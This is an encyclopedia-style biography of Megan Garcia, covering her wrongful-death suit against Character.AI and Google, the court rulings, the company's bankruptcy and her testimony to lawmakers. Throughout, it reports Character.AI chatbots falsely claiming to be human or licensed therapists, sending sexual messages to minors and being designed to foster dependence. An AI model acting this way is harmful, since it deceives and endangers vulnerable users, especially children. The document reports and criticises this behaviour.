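# Megan Garcia: Florida lawyer, plaintiff against Character.AI and chatbot-safety advocate

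## Her legal career and her decision to sue

Megan Garcia is a Florida attorney who campaigns for limits on the chatbots that children use. She came to public attention in October 2024, when she sued the makers of Character.AI, an app on which users talk with AI characters, over her son's death. She filed a wrongful death suit, a civil case in which survivors seek damages from those they hold responsible for a death. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), her written statement to a US Senate subcommittee, she said she was the first person in the country to bring such a suit against an AI company over a suicide. The companies settled in January 2026. A Project Syndicate commentator who watched her speak at the Senate that May counted her among "the most consequential figures" in the fight to regulate AI.

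Garcia was 40 and had a law practice when she sued Character.AI, according to People's *Why Grieving Family Went Public with Teen’s Addiction to AI Bot*, an interview from November 2024. The ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* gives her firm's name as Megan L. Garcia Law. Her law school, the year she joined the bar and her field of practice do not appear to be public. Aspen Ideas' *Megan Garcia*, her speaker's biography for a 2025 festival, covers her foundation, her lawsuit and her broadcast interviews but does not mention that she is a lawyer.

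Garcia was the client in the lawsuit and did not argue it herself, although journalists often mention that she is a lawyer. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project represented her. The latter, now called Tech Justice Law, lists both of the boy's parents as clients on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, but the press release on the filing names only Garcia as the plaintiff.

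It is hard to say how much Garcia's legal training helped her, since she has said little about it in her main interviews. She mentioned her practice once to People, saying she had stepped away from it for three months. The fullest remark comes from Meetali Jain, one of her lawyers and the director of Tech Justice Law. In *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024), a podcast transcript from the Center for Humane Technology, Jain said that Garcia, as an attorney herself, arrived already seeing the lawsuit as one piece of a much larger puzzle. Jain said the other pieces were public debate, new legislation and pressure on regulators to use their existing powers. Jain was speaking warmly of her own client, but her account fits what Garcia went on to do.

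### Companion chatbots and Character.AI

A companion chatbot is an AI program built to hold continuing, personal conversations as a friend, partner or fictional character. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict the next word. General assistants such as ChatGPT run on the same kind of model, and some people grow attached to those too. But companies design companions to encourage emotional bonds, according to Robbie Torney, who leads the AI programme at the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. He told Futurism that companions are also designed to adapt their personality to the user's taste and to play roles such as mentor, therapist or romantic partner, and that children may recognise these features and still be unable to resist them. He was reasoning from research on social media and dependence on technology. Comprehensive research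 on companion chatbots and the adolescent brain barely existed when Futurism published its feature in 2025.

Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022 and released phone apps in 2023. Users chose from a large library of characters and exchanged text messages with them or talked to them through a voice feature. The company marketed this as "AI that feels alive", a slogan quoted in the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*. Character.AI reported about 20 million monthly users. It would not say how many were minors but acknowledged that the number was substantial.

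Other users created most of the characters by supplying a name, a picture and some general instructions, and the company's own language model generated every reply. Responsibility for those replies became one of the main issues between Garcia and the company, so it matters how much control users had. Camille Carlton, policy director at the Center for Humane Technology, said on the podcast that users could steer a character only through those instructions, and that the model often departed from them. Jain said that in a test, her team told new characters not to kiss or engage in any sexual activity, but the characters did so within minutes. Jain was by then suing the company and gave no figures, but Futurism's reporters saw something similar. Using a decoy account registered to a minor, they opened a chat with a character that the app had recommended and received sexual advances without any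 prompting.

Users who published a character could not read its chats with other people, and parents could not see their children's chats. Character.AI could read them all, and it used them for training under its terms of use. Its investors valued this practice. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, led a $150 million investment in March 2023 that valued Character.AI at $1 billion when it had no revenue, and one of the firm's partners praised companies that could build a "magical data feedback loop". Garcia told Futurism that, as a parent, she found the use of chats for training terrifying.

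Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021. They had worked together at Google on a chatbot named Meena, but left in frustration after Google declined to release it, saying that it needed more testing and that its risks to the public were unclear. Shazeer later said that Character.AI aimed to get something out and let users decide what it was good for. Garcia's side took this as an admission that the company had released an untested product, though start-ups commonly talk this way.

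Google supplied Character.AI with cloud computing from at least the spring of 2023. In August 2024 it paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the company's technology and brought Shazeer, De Freitas and about 30 of their colleagues back to Google. Jain suspected that Google had quietly encouraged the app's development so that it could benefit from the technology without putting its own name to it. Google denied any such role. Its spokesman José Castaneda said in Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app. Character.AI also described the licence as a one-time transaction with no continuing relationship, in a statement to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Is a Chatbot Responsible for her Son’s Death?* (2025). These ties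 are well documented, but the case settled before a jury could decide whether they made Google answerable for the product.

### From February 2024 to the filing

Garcia's eldest son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after talking to chatbots on Character.AI for about ten months. Police who examined his phone told her about the app the next day, she said in *Artificial intimacy* (2026), a Financial Times podcast episode. She had never heard of Character.AI. She had warned him about strangers online and social media, and she told CBS in *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death* that she had thought he was talking to his friends.

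The app stores' age ratings, which Garcia has complained about, explain how a careful parent could miss Character.AI altogether. Apple rated the app as suitable from age 12 until about July 2024, when it raised the rating to 17, and Google's store still listed it for users of 13 and over in 2025. Garcia told Futurism that a parent who saw such a rating would assume that "somebody had to have gated this".

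Garcia took three months off work to investigate. She went through her son's journal, computer and phone, and later obtained logs of his conversations. She also read posts about the app on Reddit, where adults and children compared their experiences and some of the children asked whether the characters were real people. Every chat carried a notice that its contents were made up, but Jain said that characters presented as therapists would insist within minutes that they were licensed human professionals. The posts showed Garcia that her son was far from the only young person in this kind of relationship with a chatbot, though anonymous posts could not establish how widespread the confusion was. "The more I looked into it, the more concerned I got," she told the ABA Journal.

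Jain first heard from Garcia in an email on a Friday afternoon. Jain recalls that this was about two months after the death; The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026) dates it to May 2024. Jain phoned her and knew within minutes, she said, that this was the case her organisation had been expecting. Public debate about AI had until then been mostly hypothetical, and Jain had assumed that the first concrete case of harm from a chatbot would involve a child. She had founded Tech Justice Law the year before, and this became her first case.

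Jain believes other lawyers had already turned down the case. She told TIME, in *Meetali Jain* (2026), that they had assumed the company would get it dismissed. TIME names none of them, so her explanation rests on her word, but it is plausible. A defendant can file a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to end a case early because the claims would fail in law even if every alleged fact were true. Technology companies had two strong grounds for such motions. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech. Jain named both as obstacles that lawyers repeatedly face in suits against technology companies. Her team hoped to get past Section 230 by arguing that the company's own model, not a user, had produced the words. They proposed to treat the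 app as a defective product. No one could be sure that a court would agree, and a lawyer paid only on success would have had good reason to decline.

The search may have been more complicated than Jain's account suggests. In February 2026 an Orlando law firm asked the court for a share of the fees from the settlement, and a former attorney called its claims "baseless", according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The judge ordered the firm to produce documents supporting its claims.

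Garcia also approached the Social Media Victims Law Center, where she met its founder, Matthew Bergman. Published accounts do not make clear whether this was before or after she emailed Jain. Bergman had practised law for more than 30 years and had set up the centre in 2021 to represent families who blamed social media companies for harm to their children. He applied product liability law, which holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products or missing warnings, to online platforms. This approach was close to what Garcia's case needed. Tech Justice Law specialised instead in cases chosen for their potential to change how the law treats technology, and worked with policy advocates and technologists as well as lawyers.

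The third organisation involved, the Center for Humane Technology, is a non-profit that works on the incentives behind social media and AI. It did not represent Garcia, but it gave her lawyers expert advice, according to the press release on the filing, *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot’s Predatory, Deceptive Practices*. It also publicised the case on its podcast. Much of the early public explanation of how Character.AI worked therefore came from people who were helping Garcia to sue it.

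After finding lawyers, Garcia still had to decide whether to go public. A lawsuit would expose her son's private messages and journal to strangers, and she told People that she "deliberated for months" because she still wanted to protect him. She asked herself whether she was only trying to prove that she had been a good mother, and decided that she was not. She said she wanted to alert parents who still had time to look at their children's phones. Her resolve grew after she heard from other families. A few mothers told her that they had found Character.AI months earlier and tried to block it, but their children reached it on friends' phones or through gaps in a school's firewall. Garcia took this as evidence that the app was addictive. It may equally show how determined teenagers are to get round any block, but in either case, telling parents to watch more closely was unlikely to be enough.

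Garcia sued about five months after her first contact with Jain. In between, Google made a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI, and the two founders she was suing were working for Google again by the time her lawyers filed. They filed the complaint in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida on 23 October 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*, though Law360 gives the date as 22 October. In the press release, Garcia said she was speaking out to warn other families and to demand accountability from Character.AI, its founders and Google.

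## Her lawsuit against Character.AI and Google

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (No. 6:24-cv-01903) lasted about fifteen months and never reached a jury. The most important ruling came in May 2025, when Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of Garcia's claims go ahead without deciding whether her allegations were true.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, Inc., which makes Character.AI, its founders Shazeer and De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Her lawyers filed an amended complaint on 9 November 2024, according to Tech Policy Press, and later dropped Alphabet. On 1 July 2025 they amended it again to add the boy's father, Sewell Setzer Jr., as a plaintiff. Reuters described the case more cautiously than Garcia did, calling it one of the first of its kind.

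### The allegations

Conway summarised the complaint in her order, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). Because she was ruling on motions to dismiss, her summary gives Garcia's version of events, not the court's findings. Garcia's son died on 28 February 2024, but the order gives the year as 2025. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) wrongly puts the death in April 2024.

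Garcia alleged that the company had designed its characters to pass for people. They stuttered and said "uhm", an ellipsis appeared while they "typed", and many insisted they were human when users asked. She also alleged that the app did not verify users' ages and gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content. By her account, her son became addicted within a couple of months, characters drew him into romantic and sexual exchanges, and his mental health and schoolwork declined until his death.

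Her lawyers' main claims were in product liability, which in its strict form does not require proof that the maker was careless. They said that the app was defective and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers. They also claimed negligence and "negligence per se", which treats the breach of a safety law as negligence in itself. They based the latter on a Florida statute against simulating sexual activity online for a viewer under 16. They alleged that the company had violated the state's consumer protection act by misleading users into thinking that characters were real people, some of them licensed therapists. They sought the return of what the company had gained from the boy's data and his $9.99 monthly subscription, under a claim of unjust enrichment. Garcia also sought damages for wrongful death and for the intentional infliction of emotional distress.

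Google had not released the app, so Garcia's lawyers needed separate grounds for suing it. They argued that Google had in effect supplied a component of the product, as a parts maker supplies a car company, and that it had knowingly helped Character Technologies do wrong.

### The defences

The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment protects chatbot output as speech. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, an analysis from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes Character.AI's motion to dismiss, in which the lawyers pointed out that courts had repeatedly thrown out negligence and product liability suits over allegedly harmful speech, including speech blamed for a minor's suicide. One comparison was with a case about an Ozzy Osbourne song. The parents of a young man who had died by suicide after listening to Osbourne's music sued the singer and his record company,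 and in 1988 a California appeals court held that the First Amendment barred their claims.

The comparison was a serious one, since Garcia's son, like Osbourne's listener, had encountered words rather than a faulty machine. AEI's analyst thought that "a mountain of case-law precedent" supported the company. But Osbourne and his co-writers chose the words of their song, whereas nobody at Character Technologies chose what a character would say to Garcia's son. Much of the legal argument concerned whether that difference mattered.

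The company also relied on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, since Garcia wanted a court order that would change how the chatbots worked for everyone. Its lawyers warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to a news report on Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site. In the same report, the company said it cared deeply about users' safety and aimed to provide a space that was "engaging and safe".

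Their other general defence was that Character.AI was a service, not a product, so product liability law did not apply. Conway's order does not mention Section 230, the law on user posts that Jain had expected to be an obstacle.

Google denied designing or managing the app. It said it was only an investor and cloud services supplier and had not known of any wrongdoing. The founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, and Shazeer swore in an affidavit that he had never lived or done business in the state.

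The two sides also disagreed about causation. Florida courts do not usually hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide unless they had custody of that person, as a hospital does. The defendants said they had no such relationship with Garcia's son. On the failure to warn, they argued that a warning might have changed nothing, because Garcia had not shown that she monitored her son's use of technology or habitually read software warnings. According to Garcia's own complaint, a therapist who did not know about Character.AI had attributed his difficulties to social media. A jury might have taken this as proof of how well hidden the app was, or as a sign that his troubles had several causes.

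### Judge Conway's order

Conway heard arguments on 28 April 2025 and signed her order on 20 May. The court filed it on 21 May, the date most accounts use.

Conway dealt with the First Amendment in two steps. In the first, she sided with the company, holding that it could invoke its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. She described users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech" as "purported" because she had yet to decide whether the output was speech. The MTSU report misstates this as a finding that users have the right.

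The company failed to persuade Conway that its chatbots' output was speech. It had likened its characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games and to people on social media, and courts had extended First Amendment protection to both. Conway replied that a resemblance was not enough and that the company had to explain how its chatbots were similar. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music. The company, she wrote, had failed to say "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech".

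Conway took guidance from Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had raised a related problem in a 2024 Supreme Court case on social media. Barrett suggested that a platform expresses itself when it writes an algorithm to remove posts with a particular message. But she doubted whether this would hold if the owners told an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and used its classifications of what was hateful, since it was unclear that any human had then made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second case "at this stage of the litigation", and concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech.

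Conway left open whether chatbot output is speech, although many summaries describe her decision as a ruling that it is not. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, writes on its case page that the judge concluded the output did not reflect the human intent needed for speech. In fact, Conway agreed with the defendants that the intent test Garcia's lawyers had proposed belonged to a different set of cases, about conduct such as flag-burning. She then declined to dismiss the claims, citing an earlier decision in which another judge had refused to end a case "in its infancy" while the law was unsettled. The company remained free to raise the defence again with evidence and better arguments, and Conway could have ruled either way.

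Free-speech advocates disliked the ruling for a different reason. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), on its case page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's analysis "cursory" and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal at once when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Postponing the question is therefore a real burden on companies if the First Amendment does protect chatbot output, since they may have to litigate for years before a court says so. Conway's caution is easier to defend if one thinks the answer depends on how the model produces its replies, which she could not learn from a motion.

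#### The app and its ideas

Conway's treatment of product liability may matter more to later cases. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products, and they disagree about whether social media platforms are products. Conway looked to a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The judge in that case treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the software, not an idea it conveyed.

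Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI. She held that it was a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia's complaints about the absence of age checks, reporting tools and content controls concerned the product, as did her complaint about the decision to give characters human mannerisms. Her complaints about sexual conversations and remarks on suicide concerned content, but Conway reasoned that the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible, so the claims could proceed.

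The distinction between design and speech would have been hard to maintain at trial. Leaving out an age check is clearly a design choice. Giving a chatbot a stutter is one too, but the user reads the stutter as part of a sentence, so a company could argue that penalising it means penalising speech. Garcia's lawyers would also have had to show that the design caused the harm, without relying only on jurors' horror at the conversations.

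#### The other claims

Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* attributes the dismissal to Garcia's failure to allege sufficiently outrageous conduct. Conway also reasoned that even if the conduct was outrageous, the company had directed it at the boy and not at his mother, who was not present when it happened.

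Some of the claims survived narrowly. Conway let the negligence per se claim stand because neither side had properly argued whether the exchanges amounted to simulated sexual activity under the statute. The consumer protection claim survived because Garcia alleged that her son took the characters for real people, though Conway noted that Garcia had never alleged he believed the therapist characters were licensed. On ordinary negligence, Conway found no support for the argument that the company had controlled the boy, but she applied a broader Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk must take steps to reduce it.

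Google also stayed in the case. Garcia had alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised computing. Conway said that using similar technology would not have been enough to make Google a parts supplier. To assess what Google knew, Conway relied on internal warnings that users might read too much meaning into the words of LaMDA, a language model that Character.AI's founders had worked on at Google. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objected that the court could not consider anything Google might have done to correct the problem after 2021. He is right that old worries about one model are thin evidence of what Google knew about another company's app, but at this stage Conway had to decide only whether the allegations were plausible.

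Garcia's lawyers conceded that neither founder had the usual ties to Florida, but argued that the company was the founders' "alter ego", meaning that the two men dominated it so completely that its separate existence was a fiction. Conway denied the founders' motions for the time being and gave the lawyers 90 days to look for evidence.

### Shazeer's evidence and the withheld messages

Shazeer handed over about 430 documents and renewed his objection on 19 August 2025. Garcia attached his motion and sworn declaration to her Senate testimony the following month. In the declaration, he said that Character Technologies had a working board, outside accountants and about 150 employees by the time he left, and that he had become a minority shareholder in 2023. His lawyers added that the alter ego rule applied only to companies based in Florida, and Character Technologies was based in California.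 Garcia's side replied on 8 September that nobody had disputed the court's power over the company itself, and that an executive who personally directs wrongdoing can be sued where the harm occurs.

Shazeer's declaration also bore on the case against Google. He swore that Character.AI's model contained no proprietary Google code or data. He said that the company had bought most of its early computing power from Microsoft and Oracle, and had chosen Google's cloud in May 2023 after considering a rival. If so, Google's computing could hardly have been indispensable from the start. But Shazeer was a defendant with an interest in the outcome, and no jury weighed his account against the documents.

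Garcia already had logs of many of her son's conversations. She told the Senate that she had learned through the lawsuit of more messages he sent shortly before he died. Her lawyers had read them and cited them in their reply to the founders, but she was not allowed to read them because Character Technologies had claimed them as confidential "trade secrets". "This is unconscionable," she said, and she asked Congress to guarantee parents access to their children's data.

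Companies in litigation often share documents with the other side's lawyers on condition that the clients do not see them, usually to keep source code or business plans from a competitor. A child's own messages seem much less likely to contain commercial secrets, though the company might have argued that its model's replies revealed something about how the product worked. Garcia did not give the company's reasons in her testimony.

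### The settlement

Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. Garcia's case was one of five that Character.AI settled, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report published by Egypt Independent. The parties later issued a joint statement but did not disclose the terms.

The case settled before a jury could decide whether Character.AI was defective, whether it caused the boy's death or whether Google shared the blame. The settlement also left the First Amendment question as it stood after Conway's May 2025 order. The Center for Humane Technology called her order "a significant precedent", but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Lawyers for other families can cite it as an example of a judge letting such claims proceed. Chatbot companies can still make every argument that Character Technologies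 made, and can address Conway's criticism that the company had not explained its analogies.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Nine months later, on 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) gives this date, although CNN reported it as 13 October. Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company deal with its debts under court supervision and, if it wishes, sell its assets. Character Technologies proposed to sell all its assets "free and clear" of claims, so that a buyer would, as far as possible, not inherit its legal troubles.

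Character.AI attributed its bankruptcy to more than litigation. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Garcia had settled by then, so the potential liabilities were presumably to other people. CNN also mentioned competition from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The company, which had been valued at $1 billion in 2023, reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million.

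The planned sale included users' chats. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Thirty-nine states, the District of Columbia and the US Trustee (a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies) then asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the judge. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

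Opposition to the sale grew once a bidder appeared. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed on 13 November, offered $10 million for the app and its data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the offer depended on a court order transferring the chats without further consent from users. Character Technologies tried to keep secret who backed the bidder, but the judge made it name Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, gives the states' estimate that the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

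The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* includes Florida among them. By 30 November the court had ordered the appointment of an ombudsman after all, according to a release from North Carolina's attorney general covered in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a much higher bid. The company valued the bid at more than $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December. Faisal (2026) reported in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that about $24.7 million of that was cash. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims the company held.

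Character Technologies denied that it was selling data to a data broker and said that the buyer would keep the app running and let existing users keep their chats. It also said that the buyer would not receive accounts or data of users under 18. This would meet the states' most serious objection only if the company knows which of its users are minors, and Garcia had alleged that the app did not confirm ages. The announcement also leaves unclear what will happen to an adult user's conversations from when they were 16.

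The sale still needs the court's approval. A hearing is set for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of that month. Bergman declined to comment to CNN on the bankruptcy, and Garcia does not appear to have spoken about it publicly.

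## Her testimony and proposals to lawmakers

Garcia began testifying to legislators before Conway ruled on the motions to dismiss. The Digital Democracy database, which the news organisation CalMatters maintains, lists her appearances before California committees on 8 April, 29 April and 8 July 2025. On 16 September she testified to the US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism and made six requests of Congress.

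The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), the official record, lists four other witnesses: Torney of Common Sense Media; the psychologist Mitch Prinstein; Matthew Raine, whose son Adam died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT; and a Texas mother who appeared as Jane Doe. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, said he had invited Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and other executives. None came, so nobody there defended the products.

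### Her argument about design

Garcia told the senators that her son's death followed from choices the companies had made to keep children talking. In her written statement, she cited the chatbots' human mannerisms, flattery that validated whatever a child felt, a memory that built up a psychological profile, constant availability, and a possessive manner that drew children away from real people. She thought the motive was commercial, because "capturing our children's emotional dependence means market dominance". When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked why a company's chatbot would send sexual messages to a child, Garcia answered, "I believe it's for engagement." She said teenagers are curious about sex, and this curiosity kept them in conversations that could last four hours.

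Garcia had better evidence about the design than about the motive. Anyone who opened the app could see the chatbots' mannerisms, but she had to infer what the company intended, partly from its founders' remarks on podcasts. Shazeer, for example, had said that the product would not replace Google but "replace your mom". She wrote that he had "bragged" about this, but when she spoke she said that he had "joked". If he was joking, the remark is weak evidence of a plan. The sexual content may also have come from the training material, since Torney and Prinstein both pointed out that chatbots learn from across the internet, including its worst parts. But a company that notices such conversations and lets them continue because they hold users' attention has still made a choice about its product.

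Prinstein supported part of her argument. He said adolescents are unusually sensitive to social feedback and poor at stopping themselves, which makes an endlessly agreeable chatbot hard for them to leave. He also told the senators that researchers urgently needed to study AI's long-term effects, because the technology was so new.

### The six requests

#### State liability and consumer law

Garcia first asked Congress to protect state product liability and consumer protection law. This would let people keep suing companies under state law, as she had under Florida's, without imposing any new duty on companies.

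Garcia feared preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Garcia wrote a letter opposing the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties had also objected, so her letter can only have been a small part of the pressure.

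Supporters of preemption worry about a patchwork of state rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states in a single year. A company could have to build a different age check and crisis procedure for each state. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) warns that this would complicate compliance while doing little to protect children.

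At the hearing, Klobuchar gave the usual reply that Congress had passed almost nothing on AI, so if it stopped the states from acting, "we would basically have nothing". She asked whether any witness favoured stopping them. "I don't," said Garcia, and nobody else did either. The patchwork of state laws is a good argument for a national standard but a poor one for a moratorium with nothing in its place. It is also a weaker argument against liability law, which already differs from state to state for cars and toys.

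Congress could, however, preempt state chatbot rules and still let families sue, which would satisfy the wording of Garcia's first request. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September 2026 that would override state AI laws and give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. The bill's effect on someone in Garcia's position would depend largely on who could enforce that duty.

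Others at the hearing wanted more than Garcia did on liability. Senator Richard Durbin promoted his AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal right to sue AI companies. Jane Doe asked Congress to keep such cases out of private arbitration. She said Character.AI had forced her into arbitration by citing a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. Garcia's six requests do not mention arbitration, although state liability laws are of little use to families who cannot get into court.

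#### Romantic and sexual output

Garcia also asked Congress to stop companies from letting their chatbots engage children with "romantic or sensual" output. The phrase matches leaked Meta guidelines that Hawley displayed at the hearing, which described such conversations with a child as acceptable. To comply, a company would have to filter both flirtation and explicit sex out of minors' chats.

This raises a free speech problem. The Supreme Court has long allowed states to keep sexually explicit material from minors, but it has made no similar exception for romance. A crude filter might also block discussion of *Romeo and Juliet* or answers to a 15-year-old's questions about a first relationship. Legislators could avoid most of these problems by regulating the roles a chatbot plays instead of the subjects it discusses, so that it could explain a love story to a child but not pose as the child's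 girlfriend.

#### Age assurance, safety tests and crisis protocols

Her third request was to require companies to use age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or checking a user's age before giving access. Companies would also have to test their products for safety and have a set procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

Garcia went further when Senator Katie Britt asked each witness which one change would matter most. She said chatbots in their current form were not safe for children, and she wanted age verification strict enough to keep everyone under 18 off them. Taken literally, this would stop a teenager from using a general assistant for algebra. Torney, answering the same question, wanted to bar minors only from AI companions.

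The main objection to a ban is that it would cut teenagers off from useful tools. For this reason, Ambrose prefers parental controls and narrow safeguards to blanket bans. Jane Doe's experience counts against relying on parents, since her son got past the screen-time limits and parental controls she had set. Torney added that only 37 per cent of parents knew their children were using AI.

Torney's narrower ban would preserve most of the useful tools, but it depends on clearly distinguishing companions from assistants. Raine's testimony showed how hard that is. His son started using ChatGPT for homework and was confiding in it within months. A ban that covered only apps sold as companions would not have kept him from using ChatGPT.

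Age checks also reduce privacy, even for adults, because a company cannot pick out the children without checking everyone. If it demands identity documents or face scans, it collects sensitive data that thieves can steal. California tried to limit this loss of privacy with AB 1043, a law of October 2025. Under the law, a parent enters a child's age, and app developers receive only an age bracket. Engadget's *California enacts age-gate law for app stores* notes that nobody has to upload a photo ID. But the bracket is only as accurate as the age someone typed in, and the "proper age verification" that Garcia wanted sounds stricter. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites in June 2025, but a chatbot that also helps with schoolwork is a harder case.

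#### Parents' access to data

Garcia's fourth request, for guaranteed access to children's data, arose from the trade-secrets dispute in her own case. She did not say whether a parent should be able to read a living teenager's chats at any time, or whether the right should weaken as the child grows older.

Those details matter because a teenager may have good reason to hide a conversation from a parent, for instance when it concerns abuse at home. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) makes a related complaint about another federal bill.

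Klobuchar asked Garcia a narrower question, whether parents should have the right to know that their child was using a chatbot and whether the conversations showed that the child was in danger. Garcia said yes. Such a warning would reach the parents who most need it without giving them access to every chat. The privacy objection is also much weaker when the child has died and the parent is asking what happened.

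#### The First Amendment defence

Fifth, Garcia asked Congress to make clear that the First Amendment does not protect child exploitation through AI products. The courts decide what the Constitution protects, so Congress cannot settle this by passing a law, though it can write laws that are more likely to survive a challenge. Conway had left the question open in Garcia's own case.

At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal compared AI to a toaster or a car and said that a service offered for profit did not have the privilege of free expression. The car comparison helps Garcia, but the point about profit does not, because the First Amendment protects newspapers and film studios, which also work for profit. Prinstein made a more useful distinction at the hearing when he said that the problem was a product's functions, such as programming that tricks children into believing they are talking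 to a human, and not its content.

A law based on Prinstein's distinction would cover most of Garcia's requests. It would not easily cover her proposed ban on romantic output, because the ban would restrict what a chatbot may say. The ban is probably the request most vulnerable to the defence she wanted Congress to rule out.

#### Continued investigations

Finally, Garcia asked the senators to keep investigating the industry's business practices and incentives. She told Britt that Congress could force companies to release their research because the companies, unlike the public, knew what their products did. Internal documents would also be the best test of her claims about the companies' motives.

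The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, announced an inquiry into seven companies on 11 September, five days before Garcia spoke in the Senate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* says that testimony from parents in state legislatures and the Senate prompted investigations by the commission and Congress. Garcia's Senate testimony came too late to prompt the commission's inquiry, but her lawsuit and her appearances in California may have contributed to it, as may other families' cases.

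### California's laws

California acted before Congress did. Garcia supported two bills there in 2025, and only one became law.

#### SB 243

State senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego, wrote SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots. Garcia spoke in support of it before the California Senate Judiciary Committee in April (*Companion chatbots*, 2025) and at an Assembly hearing in July. She also joined Padilla at a press conference on the day of the July hearing. A photo in StateScoop's *Citing risk to kids, California bill targets controversial AI ‘companion’ chatbots* shows her on stage there with two other senators and the head of the Transparency Coalition, a non-profit that supported the bill.

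*First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, credits Garcia with the press conference and with testimony at several hearings, but not with drafting any of the bill's text. It also describes another family's influence. After learning of Adam Raine's death, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature in August to press for safeguards. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1 and the Senate by 33 to 3. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

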